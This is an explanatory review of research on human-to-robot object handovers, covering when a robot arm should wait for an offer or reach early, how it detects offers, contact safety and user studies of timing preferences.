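# When a robot should wait for a human handover instead of taking an object

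## What happens when a person hands an object to a robot

A handover is the passing of an object directly from one hand to another. Engineers would like robots in workshops, hospitals and homes to do this as well as people do. *Object Handovers*, a survey by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), describes a handover as a joint action in which one agent, the giver, transfers an object to another, the receiver. In most of the studies reviewed, the robot was the giver. When the person is the giver, the robot's motor-driven gripper has to close on an object while human fingers are still holding it, so the timing of the robot's movements matters a great deal.

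Suppose a person stands at a kitchen counter holding an empty mug, and a nearby robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to put the mug in the dishwasher next. Waiting means that the arm stays where it is until the person's hand has stopped in front of it, or until the person has put the mug between the gripper's fingers. In an early reach, the arm sets off while the person's hand is still moving, so that gripper and mug arrive at about the same time. An offer is any movement, posture or speech by which the person shows that they want the robot to have the mug now. Taking means that the gripper closes on the mug when the person has made no offer or has not finished making one.

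A robot can reach early without taking the object, because reaching early depends on when the arm starts moving and taking depends on when the gripper closes. The arm can come forward, stop a little short of a mug and let the person complete the offer. But if the person draws the mug back for a last sip, and the gripper follows and closes on it, the robot has taken the mug. *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage, 2023) would not count that as a handover. Its definition requires both people to be active while both are touching the object, and excludes cases in which one person pulls the object out of another's hand.

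The person could also put the mug down on the counter and let the robot pick it up from there, which Ortenzi and colleagues call an indirect handover. The receiver can then choose when and how to grasp the object, and the gripper stays away from the person's fingers. But the receiver has to move more, and sometimes there is no surface within reach, as when a mechanic is lying under a car. Almost all the robotics research that Ortenzi and colleagues found deals with direct handovers.

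### Before contact and after it

Ortenzi and colleagues divide a handover into two phases. The pre-handover phase covers everything before the receiver first touches the object, including the request, the giver's grasp, the carrying, and the looks and gestures. The physical exchange runs from that first touch until the giver's hand has left the object. Robotics researchers still use this division, for example in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026). When a robot waits or reaches early, it does so in the pre-handover phase.

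During the first phase, the two partners have to settle what will change hands, when, and where. *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reports how five pairs of strangers did this in a room furnished as a kitchen, where one person fetched household objects for the other. In 58% of the trials, the giver came close and moved the object toward the receiver's hand, and the receiver then took hold of it. In 34%, the giver held the object out while the two were still more than their combined arm lengths apart, and the receiver reached out too. In the remaining 7% or so, the receiver held out a hand, ready to grab, without looking up, and the giver put the object into it. So receivers sometimes just hold out a hand and wait, but more often they move to help complete the handover.

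Kopnarski and colleagues give an average duration of about 500 milliseconds for the second phase with a 90-gram object. Döhring, Müller and Joch (2020), in *Grip-force modulation in human-to-human object handovers*, measured 643 milliseconds with a 1.8-kilogram object when the receiver reached at medium speed. They also point out that this leaves little time for correction. A person needs roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond to something felt through the fingers, so about 200 milliseconds pass before the giver can respond to the receiver's response. By then a third of the exchange is over, or more if the object is light. Much of what the hands do in this phase therefore has to depend on what each partner anticipated.

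### How two people divide the work

Ortenzi and colleagues repeat a conclusion from research on pairs of people, that the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing of the transfer. The evidence comes from instrumented objects that record each hand's grip force and how much of the weight it carries. *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* recounts the finding that receivers control timing by adjusting how quickly they take over the load according to the object's weight. Givers hold on a little longer than they need to, until the receiver is pulling with slightly more than the object's weight. In the recordings behind *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023), the receiver's grip became stronger than the giver's before the weight shifted across, which also protects the object.

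Givers decide when to let go largely by watching the receiver's arm, and they have the release ready before contact. In *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018) had 14 people hold out a light test object to an experimenter who reached for it at one of three speeds. When the givers could see, they began to release at the moment of contact at every speed, and they released faster when the experimenter's hand had approached faster. When they were blindfolded, they began to release late. Döhring and colleagues saw the same delay with their heavier object, where a blindfold lengthened the exchange from 643 to 796 milliseconds.

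The formula that the receiver is responsible for timing applies only to the physical exchange. Kopnarski and colleagues conclude that before contact, the giver mainly sets the timing and the receiver adjusts to it. In one of the experiments they reviewed, the giver's movement altered the receiver's, but the receiver's had no effect on the giver's. A robot built to behave like a human receiver would therefore follow the person's hand until contact and set the pace only after that. In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that the receiver is responsible for timing and infer that a robot receiver's reaction time is crucial. It may well be, and people do have preferences about it, but the premise leaves out the giver's role before contact. The evidence on receivers is also limited. Kopnarski and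 colleagues found only ten studies that met their criteria, with 189 participants in total, and in half of those studies an experimenter played the receiver.

People also adapt to the object. In 30% of handovers of a newspaper, book, cup or pot, Strabala and colleagues saw the giver turn the object to make it easier to grasp, for instance by pointing the cup's handle at the receiver. Receivers made grabbing gestures more often for a cup, a pen or a tray with a glass of water on it than for things that can safely fall. *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (2022) reports that people change their timing and contact forces when the object is hazardous. But a robot cannot count on this help. In two experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Yours or Mine*, people passing a mug to a friend turned the handle less helpfully when the mug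 was their own. If the handle is turned the wrong way, the robot has to grip whatever part of the mug the giver's fingers leave free.

### When the receiver is a machine

A person who grips someone's finger while taking a mug notices at once, because skin and china feel different. A collision also hurts both people, so both have a reason to avoid it. A robot arm feels no pain, and many grippers measure little beyond how far they have closed and how hard the motor is working. Such a gripper may be unable to distinguish a fingertip caught against the mug from a slightly thicker mug. Cameras help somewhat, but Ortenzi and colleagues note that the hand and the object hide each other from view during a grasp, when the robot most needs to tell them apart. Designers usually compensate by treating the hand as larger than it is and keeping the gripper outside that enlarged region.

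The giver also has trouble, because a jointed metal arm is harder to read than a human one. Leusmann and colleagues had their robot play a chime as its gripper closed, because without a sound people were unsure when it would close and became confused. *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2019) measured how hard a robot pulled on the object during handovers. Twenty-two people each handed a 250-gram baton to a robot arm 24 times. The robot's peak pull averaged 5.48 newtons, or 223% of the baton's weight, compared with 2.36% between two people in an earlier experiment. The earlier baton was two to three times as heavy, so the percentages exaggerate the difference, but in newtons the robot still pulled about forty times as hard. The forces fell with practice, but Pan and colleagues could not settle whether people held on because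 they did not trust the robot or whether the robot pulled before they had time to let go.

Ortenzi and colleagues note that if a robot times or judges its pull badly, the object may fall or the robot may drag the person along. The formula from human pairs addresses the first problem by making the giver responsible for the object, but it makes nobody responsible for protecting the giver's hand. People rarely need a rule for that because touch and pain usually prompt them to protect it, but an engineer has to build that protection into a robot.

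### Force, pressure and two kinds of contact

Hand contact means any touch between the robot and the giver's hand during a handover. Whether it does harm depends partly on force, measured in newtons, and on pressure, which is force divided by the area over which it acts. A 300-gram mug resting on a palm presses down with about 3 newtons. A force of 10 newtons from a rubber pad covering 2 square centimetres of skin produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre, while the same force from a metal edge touching 0.1 square centimetres produces 100. A gripper can therefore cut or bruise a hand while pushing with fairly little force.

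Safety engineers also classify contacts by whether the body part can move away. IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, describes a transient contact as one where the robot pushes a body part that can move clear, and a quasi-static contact as one where the robot clamps the body part in place. With the mug, a transient contact would be the side of the gripper knocking against the person's knuckles, after which the hand swings away. The contact is brief, and its severity depends mostly on the robot's speed and the moving mass behind the blow. A quasi-static contact would be a finger pinched between the gripper and the mug. The force lasts until the gripper opens, so a slow robot with a strong motor can do as much damage as a fast one. The pain threshold for each type of contact has to be measured.

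An early reach mainly adds to the risk of a knock, because the robot's arm and the person's hand are both moving toward the same place. Taking adds to the risk of a pinch, because a person who has not finished offering the mug may still have their fingers all the way round it.

### Collaborative robots and learned policies

For years, manufacturers sold robot arms meant to work beside people without a fence as collaborative robots, or cobots. Manufacturing Dive reports that recent revisions of the main safety standards have moved away from the label. The second edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, does not use the term "collaborative robot" and states that only an application can be collaborative, according to a passage quoted in Packaging News' *What's in a name*. An application includes the arm, gripper, object, task and surroundings. The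 change makes sense for handovers, because an arm that is harmless with a plastic cup may not be harmless with a bread knife or a mug of hot coffee. ISO (2025) accordingly has a separate clause on assessing contacts between moving parts and operators.

In many systems, an engineer writes the rules that determine when the arm moves. *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (Faris, Tadeja and Forni, 2025) describes a controller of this sort, which steers the arm as though imaginary mechanical parts linked it to the object. When the object turned or shifted once during the approach, the arm adapted and took about four seconds on average to reach the object. An engineer who wants such a robot to wait can program the arm not to advance until the hand has been still for a set time.

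A learned policy has no obvious place for that condition. It is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements, and its behaviour comes from training. Some policies learn from demonstrations, like the one controlling the humanoid robot in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026), which hands packages to people using camera images and touch sensors in its fingertips. Others learn by trial and error. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), researchers trained receiving robots in simulation for 100,000 steps each, with a computer model standing in for the human giver. They kept the training procedure the same and varied the model of the giver to see how that affected the robot's learning. A policy trained this way may learn to wait for the hand if waiting worked well with the simulated giver. Nobody can tell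 from the network whether it will also wait for a real person who hesitates, or who was never offering the mug.

The first question is when a robot should wait, since waiting takes up the person's time but moving sooner can hurt their hand. The second is how anyone can know, before the robot is standing at the counter, that it will wait when it should.

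## How a robot can tell that an object is being offered

To wait for an offer, a robot must be able to recognise one. *Gesture Recognition for Initiating Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Kwan, Tan and Cosgun, 2020) gives the example of a person who happens to be holding a phone near a robot, which should not grasp it. Many experiments avoid this problem because every trial is an offer. When Strabala and colleagues had five people hand objects to their robot HERB, it completed 83% of 70 handovers. But nobody held an object for any other purpose, so the experiment could not measure how often HERB would reach for something that nobody was offering.

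Strabala and colleagues point out that two people can agree on the object, time and place of a handover at different moments. A mechanic under a car asks for a wrench and holds out a hand, which settles the object and the place. The assistant settles the time by putting the wrench in the mechanic's hand. Someone giving out flyers on a busy pavement holds one out first, but nothing is agreed until a passer-by reaches for it. A robot has to work this out from its sensors, and every signal that people use in a handover also occurs when they are doing something else.

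### Six signals and their lookalikes

Robots usually measure carrying posture with a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in view, and software that estimates the positions of the person's shoulders, elbows and wrists. In Strabala and colleagues' first kitchen study, givers carried objects with both hands 66% of the time, although none of the objects was heavy. Just before stopping in front of the receiver, they let go with one hand and reached out with the other. The researchers interpret the two-handed carry as a sign that the giver is not yet ready, though some givers may just have been careful with a glass of water. People also let go with one hand to open a cupboard, and someone who holds a mug by its handle throughout never gives this signal.

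Eye-tracking glasses measure gaze well, but *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) notes that eye trackers can be intrusive and need calibration. A camera on the robot can give a rougher estimate from the person's face and head angle. Givers often make no eye contact. For *Meet Me where I'm Gazing* (2014), Moon, Zheng and colleagues filmed 12 volunteers passing water bottles to one another. In 68% of 120 handovers, the giver looked at the place where the bottle would change hands and never met the receiver's eyes. *Anticipatory Gaze Dynamics in Human-to-Human Object Handover* (2024), which draws on more than 3,600 trials, reports that gaze also differs between givers and receivers. A person may also look at the robot without offering it anything, for example because they are wary of its gripper or while they are drinking from a mug.

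Arm extension can be measured as the distance from the hand to the body or as the angle of the elbow. Strabala and colleagues describe a survey in which 50 people labelled pictures of a robot holding a bottle in 15 poses. People labelled four of the poses as handing over more than as anything else, and those four were the only ones with an extended arm. The researchers suggest that an outstretched arm is an inefficient posture for most other purposes. However, people also extend an arm to put a mug down on the far side of a counter, or when they gesture with it while telling a story. Pan, Skjervøy and colleagues (2017), in *Automated detection of handovers using kinematic features*, combined 22 measures of the giver's body, such as joint angles and distances from the receiver, and separated handovers from other movements with up to 97.5% accuracy. Kwan and colleagues reached 90.6% using single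 photographs of people with apples, half of which showed offers, but a photograph cannot show whether an arm is going out or coming back.

The robot measures hand speed by comparing the object's distance in successive images. A moving hand may be bringing the object to the robot or moving it out of the robot's way. Speed also depends on the object. Duarte, Raković and Santos-Victor (2022) inferred how full a cup was from the movements of the person handling it in *Robot Learning Physical Object Properties from Human Visual Cues*, so a person who approaches slowly may be carrying a full cup rather than be undecided about handing it over.

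To judge an object's orientation, the robot's camera system has to recognise the object and its angle while fingers cover part of it. In the picture survey, people were more likely to see a handover when the robot tilted the bottle toward the receiver. But people also tilt a mug to drink from it and turn a packet round to read the label. Givers in the kitchen study usually did not turn the object, so a robot that required this signal would miss most offers.

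Speech is the most explicit signal, and a microphone can pick it up when the camera's view is blocked. But "take this" may be meant for someone else in the room, or for later, when the mug is empty. Ortenzi and colleagues add that speech can worsen coordination when partners must divide their attention between looking and listening. For *Learning the Communication of Intent Prior to Physical Collaboration*, Strabala, Lee and colleagues (2012) recorded 27 pairs of people unpacking groceries and filling a picnic basket. The pairs spoke only to settle which objects they wanted, and used looks and movements to coordinate the timing.

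### What comes before the reach

The picnic study produced 248 handovers, and the participants did not know it was about handovers. For each tenth of a second, a researcher marked where each person stood, where they looked and what they were holding. The team then trained a decision tree, which classifies events through a series of questions, to distinguish the three seconds before an offer from three-second periods that did not lead to one.

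Four conditions together predicted an offer:

- The giver had not just received an object with that hand, and neither person had just been putting things down for the other to pick up.
- The giver was holding something and was not facing away.
- The giver turned to face the receiver while the receiver was looking toward the giver.
- The giver looked at the receiver or at their own hands or the object.

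Eye contact occurred before 43% of offers, compared with 11% of randomly chosen moments, but the decision tree could identify offers without it. Distance did not help either, since more than half of the offers began when the two people were over 1.5 metres apart.

The tree was right 89% of the time on the data the team used to choose among classifiers, and 82% of the time on new data. Their 2013 paper presents the 89% as the probability that an offer follows when all four conditions hold, which is a different quantity because it depends on how common offers are. The tree used a person's annotations, which a robot would have to replace with its own estimates. Many of its errors involved givers who held out an object without warning and carried on with what they were doing. One of the conditions concerns the receiver's gaze, which a person can't check when the receiver is a robot arm without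 a head.

### Offering an object or putting it down

In *Early Detection of Human Handover Intentions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people sat across a table from a robot and picked up a sponge. They then handed it to the robot, put it down for the robot to collect, or put it in its final position themselves. The researchers made these actions as alike as they could, and all three began with the same movement. They recorded gaze, hand position and brain activity, and trained classifiers to distinguish handovers from the other two actions.

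Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random handover above a random non-handover, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a neural network, gaze reached 0.80 at 1.75 seconds after the signal to start, and hand movement reached it a second later. Brain activity never reached 0.80. People took up to a second to start moving after the signal, so the classifiers recognised handovers sooner after the movement began than these times suggest. The hand tracker took only 5 readings a second, compared with 25 for gaze, which may explain part of the gap between gaze and hand movement.

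In *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction* (2026), Sun, Fu and colleagues built a collection of 5,000 video clips, over half of them computer-generated. In about a fifth of the clips, a person moves an object without meaning to hand it over. Their detector combines gaze with how fast the object approaches. On a real robot arm, it responded to 54 of 60 offers and to 2 of 30 unrelated movements. Without the check on gaze and approach, the robot responded to 25 of those 30 unrelated movements.

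This is a large improvement, but the researchers defined offers partly by gaze. Their positive examples show people looking as they bring the object forward, and their negative examples include tools passed without looking. A mechanic who holds out a wrench while still watching the engine would not count as offering it. The detector's score also can't fall. Sun and colleagues chose this so that the robot would not hesitate when a face was briefly hidden, but it means the score stays at its peak even if a person starts to hold out a mug and then draws it back for a last sip.

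### An hour with a crafting robot

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, tested a learned system during a longer task. Their mobile robot carried materials in a basket between a storage desk and a person who was building and painting a wooden birdhouse. The training data came from 20 earlier sessions of about an hour each, in which a hidden operator steered the robot through 565 handovers. The person gave something to the robot in 34% of these, and objects went both ways in another 9%. A neural network learned to predict, from 25 points on the person's upper body, when the operator would send the robot over, stretch out its arm and draw it back. Its timing was correct at least 98% of the time on recordings kept out of training.

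Twenty new people then worked with the robot under the network's control. An observer rated 37% of the handovers as bad and 46% as good. The robot often mistook gluing or painting movements for a signal and drove up or stretched out its arm too soon. The observer noted timing errors with 12 of the 20 people during assembly and with 15 during painting, and six people said they felt rushed. The 37% includes handovers in both directions and other faults, such as bumping into the birdhouse, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Because the robot held a basket, a mistaken reach interrupted people but did not close a gripper near their fingers.

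Under the operator's control, the robot spent longer at the storage desk and less time standing beside the person than it did under the network's. It also combined deliveries with returns more often, which saved trips. The operator usually began with the basket in the middle position, then adjusted the place and timing to each person as the session went on, based on what was on the desk and how far the work had got. The network received only body positions. Its choice of position matched the operator's in 92% of cases in the first fifth of a session, but in only 71 to 82% later. People trusted the operator-controlled robot more, though they felt about equally safe with both.

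### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Part of the drop from 98% occurs because the relevant moments are rare. Tian and colleagues discarded most of the moments when nothing was about to happen, to give the network a balanced set of examples. The original sessions had about 28 handovers an hour. The network was supposed to respond in the five seconds before each movement, or about 4% of the hour for any one kind of movement.

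Suppose a kitchen robot observes 1,000 episodes in which someone nearby is holding an object, and 50 of these are offers. Its detector correctly classifies 93% of offers and 93% of non-offers. It recognises 46 or 47 of the offers, but it also mistakes 7% of the other 950 episodes, or about 66, for offers. Almost three in five of its roughly 113 detections are therefore false. If half of the episodes had been offers, as in Kwan and colleagues' photographs, only 7% of the detections would have been false.

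Sun and colleagues' detector performed much like this imaginary one. At its measured rates, it would produce 45 correct alarms and 63 false ones in the same 1,000 episodes. These counts are uncertain, because 2 errors in 30 trials are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal. Sun and colleagues calculate their score as 1 / (1 + e^−(g + 2.5v)), where g is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the person is looking at the handover, and v is the object's approach speed in metres per second. The robot reaches when the score passes a threshold. Solving the formula for v gives the approach speed needed at each threshold. The last column gives the share of video frames without an offer in which the detector wrongly reported one in their tests.

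| Threshold | Speed needed with full gaze | Speed needed with no gaze | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | none | 0.16 m/s | 72.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.15 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 13.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.48 m/s | 0.88 m/s | 9.8% |

A steady look is enough to start the arm at a threshold of 0.60. At 0.90, the detector often missed the offer, so the robot did not move while the person held out the object. Sun and colleagues chose 0.80.

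A stricter rule also takes longer to satisfy, because the evidence builds up during the movement. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the gaze classifier needed another second to improve from 0.80 to 0.90. In the earlier illustration, suppose a stricter detector recognised only 80% of offers but raised false alarms in 1% of other episodes. It would correctly detect 40 offers and raise about 10 false alarms, but 10 people, instead of three or four, would be left holding out their mugs until they made the offer plainer or gave up.

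When a robot wrongly concludes that an object is being offered, the harm depends on what it does next. If the arm only moves partway forward, the person loses a little time or is startled, but if the gripper closes on the object, the robot has taken something that wasn't offered. A designer could therefore let the robot start moving on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before it closes the gripper, or have it ask when it is unsure.

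### People missing from the data

The people in these experiments are mostly young and right-handed. Tian and colleagues' two groups had average ages of 27 and 26, with one left-handed person in each. The left-handed person in the second group was one of three who complained that the robot reached to the wrong place. Khanna and colleagues' participants averaged 27 and were all right-handed. Saberpour Abadian, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *3HANDS Dataset*, recorded 946 handovers during activities such as hammering and shampooing, and let people signal however they liked, including by speaking. The signals are unusually varied, but they came from 12 right-handed people aged 21 to 33. None of these papers mentions participants who were children or who had a tremor or limited reach.

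A detector may miss clear offers from people with impaired movement or sight. Someone who looks steadily at the robot but cannot move a mug faster than 0.3 metres per second would never pass Sun and colleagues' strictest threshold. A person with limited reach may not extend the arm far enough to match the training examples, and a blind person may hold a mug out without looking at the robot. Tremor could cause a false detection, since a brief jerk toward the robot can raise a score that never comes down again.

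Training the detector on each user might help. *Towards a Gaze Informed Movement Intention Model* (2021), a paper on robots for arm rehabilitation, discusses an earlier method that learned how to combine gaze and hand movement. That method would probably fail for people with disrupted movement unless someone retrained it for each of them, which the paper describes as impractical. Khanna and colleagues trained classifiers on individual participants' data, but each person had to complete 90 trials wearing eye-tracking glasses and a cap of electrodes.

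## What experiments say about waiting and reaching early

Once a robot has detected an offer, it can start reaching immediately or wait until the person's hand has stopped. Human receivers usually start early. In *Using Human-Human Handover Data to Analyze Giver and Receiver Timing Relationships*, Megyeri, Kyrarini and colleagues (2024) tracked both partners' hands up to the point of transfer. Receivers spent much of their reach moving at the same time as the giver, and few waited for the giver's hand to arrive. They also seemed to predict the rest of the giver's movement from its beginning, and to adjust when they started so that the two hands would meet. The recordings came from a collection that Wiederhold, Megyeri and colleagues describe in *HOH*, in which 20 pairs of people took turns handing each other 136 objects.

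Megyeri and colleagues recommend that robot receivers also predict the giver's movement and plan their own early. A year later, in *Analysis of Pre-Handover Peak Speed Timing and Behavior* (2025), they compared when the two hands reached top speed, so that engineers could give robots a rhythm people find predictable. But people may not want a robot to behave like a human receiver.

### How much time an early start saves

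Nemlekar (2019), in *Object Transfer Point Estimation for Prompt Human to Robot Handovers*, timed two people over 30 handovers. The receiver's hand started moving 0.43 seconds after the giver's and reached the object at 1.21 seconds. Nemlekar's nursing robot needed an average of 2.8 seconds to plan and carry out its reach, even when it already had a good estimate of where to go. If a person's hand takes about 1.2 seconds to stop, a robot that waits for it would reach the object about four seconds after the person first moved. Starting early could therefore save this robot a little over a second.

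To start early, the robot needs an estimate of where the object will end up. Nemlekar combined two. The robot makes the first before the hand moves, from the person's position, height and arm length. In a study with 20 people, they tended to hold a bottle out about halfway between themselves and the robot. The second estimate compares the hand's movement so far with recorded demonstrations, which makes it unreliable at first. The robot aims for a weighted average:

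target = (1 − λ) × first estimate + λ × second estimate, where λ = 1 + (φ − 1)³

Here φ is the fraction of the handover completed, and λ is the weight of the second estimate. At the start λ is 0, so only the first estimate counts. λ rises to 0.49 a fifth of the way through, when the two estimates count almost equally, and to 0.875 by halfway.

With this method, the robot reached the object in 3.1 seconds on average. With the second estimate alone, it took 3.8 seconds, because Nemlekar kept the arm still until the expected error fell below 20 centimetres. Better prediction could save at most another 0.3 seconds, since the reach itself takes 2.8 seconds.

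Nemlekar assumed that the person had already made clear that they wanted to hand something over. The arm started moving when a nearby person faced the robot with an object in their hand and the distance between that hand and the expected transfer point changed by more than a millimetre between readings. Because the formula counts a change in either direction, drawing a mug back for a last sip would also start the arm moving.

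### When people want the arm to start

To find out what timing people prefer, Leusmann and colleagues had 20 participants each hand a one-litre bottle to a robot arm 40 times. A chime signalled when to pick up the bottle and hand it over. A camera tracked the participant's upper body, and a neural network trained on 1,200 handovers between people was used to detect signs of a handover in the movement. The researchers varied how early the arm responded, which produced average start times of 2.4, 3.3, 4.2, 5.2 and 6.0 seconds after the chime. After every four handovers, participants rated the timing on a scale from too early, through right, to too late. A straight line fitted to the ratings crossed "right time" at 3.38 seconds.

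The 3.38 seconds before the robot's preferred start were counted from the chime, when the bottle was still on the table. Leusmann and colleagues note that by the end of that time, people had typically picked the bottle up and their arm was approaching the place of transfer. People therefore usually preferred the robot to reach early, not to wait while they held the bottle out.

The robot's arm then took another 4.62 seconds to complete the handover, which ended eight seconds after the chime. Most participants probably held out the bottle for several of those seconds while the arm travelled. A faster arm could start later and still arrive sooner, so an engineer can't simply apply the 3.38-second figure to another robot. But participants were not judging the arrival time alone. The fitted line puts a start at 2.4 seconds on the "too early" side, even though the gripper would not have taken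 the bottle until about seven seconds after the chime. Some people apparently disliked seeing the arm move before they felt they had begun the handover.

The preference is also much less precise than two decimal places suggest. Start time explained 28% of the variance in the ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and inconsistency in each person's answers. Twenty people gave ten ratings each, but the regression treated all 200 as independent, which overstates the certainty of the fitted line. No two neighbouring start times received reliably different ratings. People found 2.4 seconds earlier than ideal and 6.0 seconds too late, with a broad acceptable range in between.

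Participants also rated the robot's warmth, competence and discomfort, along with fluency, trust and how well they worked together. Only competence and trust varied reliably with start time, and the researchers found no particular pair of start times that differed on either. They fitted a curve to each of the six ratings, and the best start times fell between 3.3 and 4.6 seconds. A designer could therefore delay this arm by about a second without lowering its ratings much. Leusmann and colleagues suggest a later start where comfort matters most, especially with dangerous objects.

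### Delays of less than a second

With a faster robot, people may notice much shorter delays. In *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character* (2019), Pan, Knoop and colleagues dressed a robot arm as a bear with a soft five-fingered hand. Eighteen Disney employees handed it a ring 30 centimetres across and then took the ring back. When a person lifted the ring from its cradle, the bear began to reach after 0.03, 0.25 or 0.75 seconds. It headed for a point about halfway between itself and the person, then began to correct its course toward the ring after the same delay again. The researchers tested each delay at average arm speeds of 0.37, 0.57 and 0.69 metres per second. The participants' hands averaged 0.64 metres per second.

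According to the paper's text, people found the robot more discomforting when it reacted almost instantly than when it reacted after 0.25 seconds, which is close to human reaction time. With a delay of 0.75 seconds, they found it less warm. Both differences were small, about a quarter and a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The paper's table assigns these scores to the opposite conditions, which would make the long delay the uncomfortable one. The abstract, results and conclusion agree, so the error is probably in the table, but the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. People also rated the fastest arm 0.43 points more discomforting than the slowest, a slightly larger effect than that of delay.

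The bear always set off before the ring reached the place of transfer, so the experiment compares early reaches only with one another, not with waiting. The robot did wait in an earlier experiment with 22 people, *Evaluating Social Perception of Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2018). Its arm did not move until the person held out a baton. The researchers measured how hard the robot pulled in these same sessions. The arm took the baton with a magnet. In the quick version, it switched the magnet on from a centimetre away and pulled the baton across the gap. In the careful version, it pressed gently against the baton and lined itself up before switching the magnet on.

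People rated the quick robot's competence at 5.2 out of 7 and the careful robot's at 4.2. They also found the quick robot less discomforting (1.6 against 2.6) when it then drew back at 10 centimetres per second. At 20 centimetres per second this advantage disappeared, and one person called the robot "brash". Pan and colleagues suggest that people valued efficiency, or were confused by a receiver that pushed when a human would have pulled. Either way, a robot that waits for the offer can still seem capable if it is quick afterwards. But the robot used a magnet, which can't pinch a finger, so these ratings do not show how people would feel about a gripper closing quickly beside their hand.

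### When the person has something else to do

In all these experiments, the handover was the person's only task. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015), in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, studied what happens when the person is busy. They first filmed eight pairs of people emptying a dish rack, with one passing plates and cups and the other putting them on a shelf. In half of the sessions, the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on the shelf. The givers responded by slowing down and, if that was not enough, by stopping.

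Givers stopped 79 times during 96 handovers to a busy receiver. They held the next dish close to their body in 35 of these pauses and held it out in only three. The other pauses came before they had picked up a dish. People waiting for a partner thus seem to avoid holding a hand out to them, perhaps because it looks like a demand.

Huang and colleagues programmed a robot arm to give dishes in the same way. About every 46 milliseconds, the program estimated what the person was doing from the speed of their hand, how far their arm was extended and how close the hand was to the robot. It compared these measurements with the recordings of human receivers, took the 35 most similar moments, and chose the activity that most of them showed. When the researchers discarded uncertain estimates, it was right about 92% of the time on recordings of people with the extra task. The robot then followed these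 steps:

1. Before each handover, pick a place to wait at random, with the same probabilities as the human givers.
2. Check whether the person is still carrying the last dish away or putting it down.
3. If they have been doing so for 1.36 seconds or more, slow down, or stop if the arm is already at the waiting place.
4. Otherwise, move at normal speed.

The 1.36-second threshold is the average time people took to carry a dish away and put it down when they had no second task. Anyone who takes longer is probably busy with something else.

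The researchers compared this adaptive robot with two others. A proactive robot fetched the next dish and held it out whether or not the person was ready, while a reactive robot waited until the person had finished before fetching it. Twenty-four people worked with all three. In the harder rounds, each dish came with an arithmetic problem, such as 7 × 2 − 2 + 6 ÷ 3 − 9 + 2 × 8 ÷ 4, which the person had to solve to find out where to put the dish.

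In the easy rounds, the three robots did not differ reliably on any measure. People could shelve a dish faster than the arm could fetch another, so they were ready for the next one whatever the robot did. In the hard rounds, the team finished soonest with the proactive robot, then the adaptive one, then the reactive one. But people rated the proactive robot lowest for fluency, intelligence, awareness and patience, and rated the other two about equally. One participant found it "stressful" to feel they had to take the next plate while still holding one and working on its problem. Another found the reactive robot "almost too slow".

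The robot was the giver here, but a person holding an object can be just as busy. Someone gluing a birdhouse may intend to hand over the glue in a moment, and a waiting gripper could hurry them. Some people who worked with Tian and colleagues' crafting robot felt rushed. Tian and colleagues concluded from participants' reactions that there may be a trade-off between responding to explicit signals and anticipating handovers. The obvious remedy is to hold the gripper back. Pan and colleagues detected no difference between a receiving arm that waited raised and one that waited lowered, but the participants in their baton experiment had nothing else to do.

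### Whether to follow the hand

An arm that sets off early can head for a fixed place or for the person's hand. Käppler, Mamaev and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing human-robot handovers*, compared the two using a robot that handed a ceramic cup to 40 people, 40 times each. The arm always set off when a camera detected the person's hand, and it moved at 0.3 metres per second on average. For half of the people, it took the same path to the same place every time. For the other half, it steered toward the hand, updating its target 30 times a second until it was 30 centimetres away, and then finished the movement without further correction.

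People in the hand-following group rated how safe they felt at 4.6 out of 5 after the first ten handovers and 4.0 after the next ten, when the fixed-path group's rating was 4.7. This gap lasted to the end of the session. Trust was also lower in the hand-following group during the second and third sets of ten handovers.

Following the hand also made no reliable difference to the time from the person's first touch to the release of the cup, or to ratings of fluency. Practice had a larger effect on the time, which fell between the first and second sets of ten from 0.80 to 0.45 seconds with the hand-following robot and from 0.67 to 0.38 seconds with the other.

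Käppler and colleagues think people trusted the robot more when it followed a fixed path because they could learn that path. After a few handovers, they knew where the cup would stop and could decide when to take it. A path that changed with every movement of their hand was harder to anticipate. The researchers acknowledge that one could argue the opposite, since an arm that heads for someone's hand makes its purpose clear. People in the hand-following group also began to take the cup earlier as the session went on, which is unexpected given that they trusted the robot less.

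Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, found that following the receiver helped when the receiver was moving. Their robot learned from 1,000 handovers between people to adjust its movement to the receiver's. It completed handovers faster than a robot that treated the receiver as stationary, and people found it more comfortable. Käppler and colleagues' participants all stood at a marked spot, where a fixed end point was already convenient. Following their hands made the arm less predictable, with little benefit.

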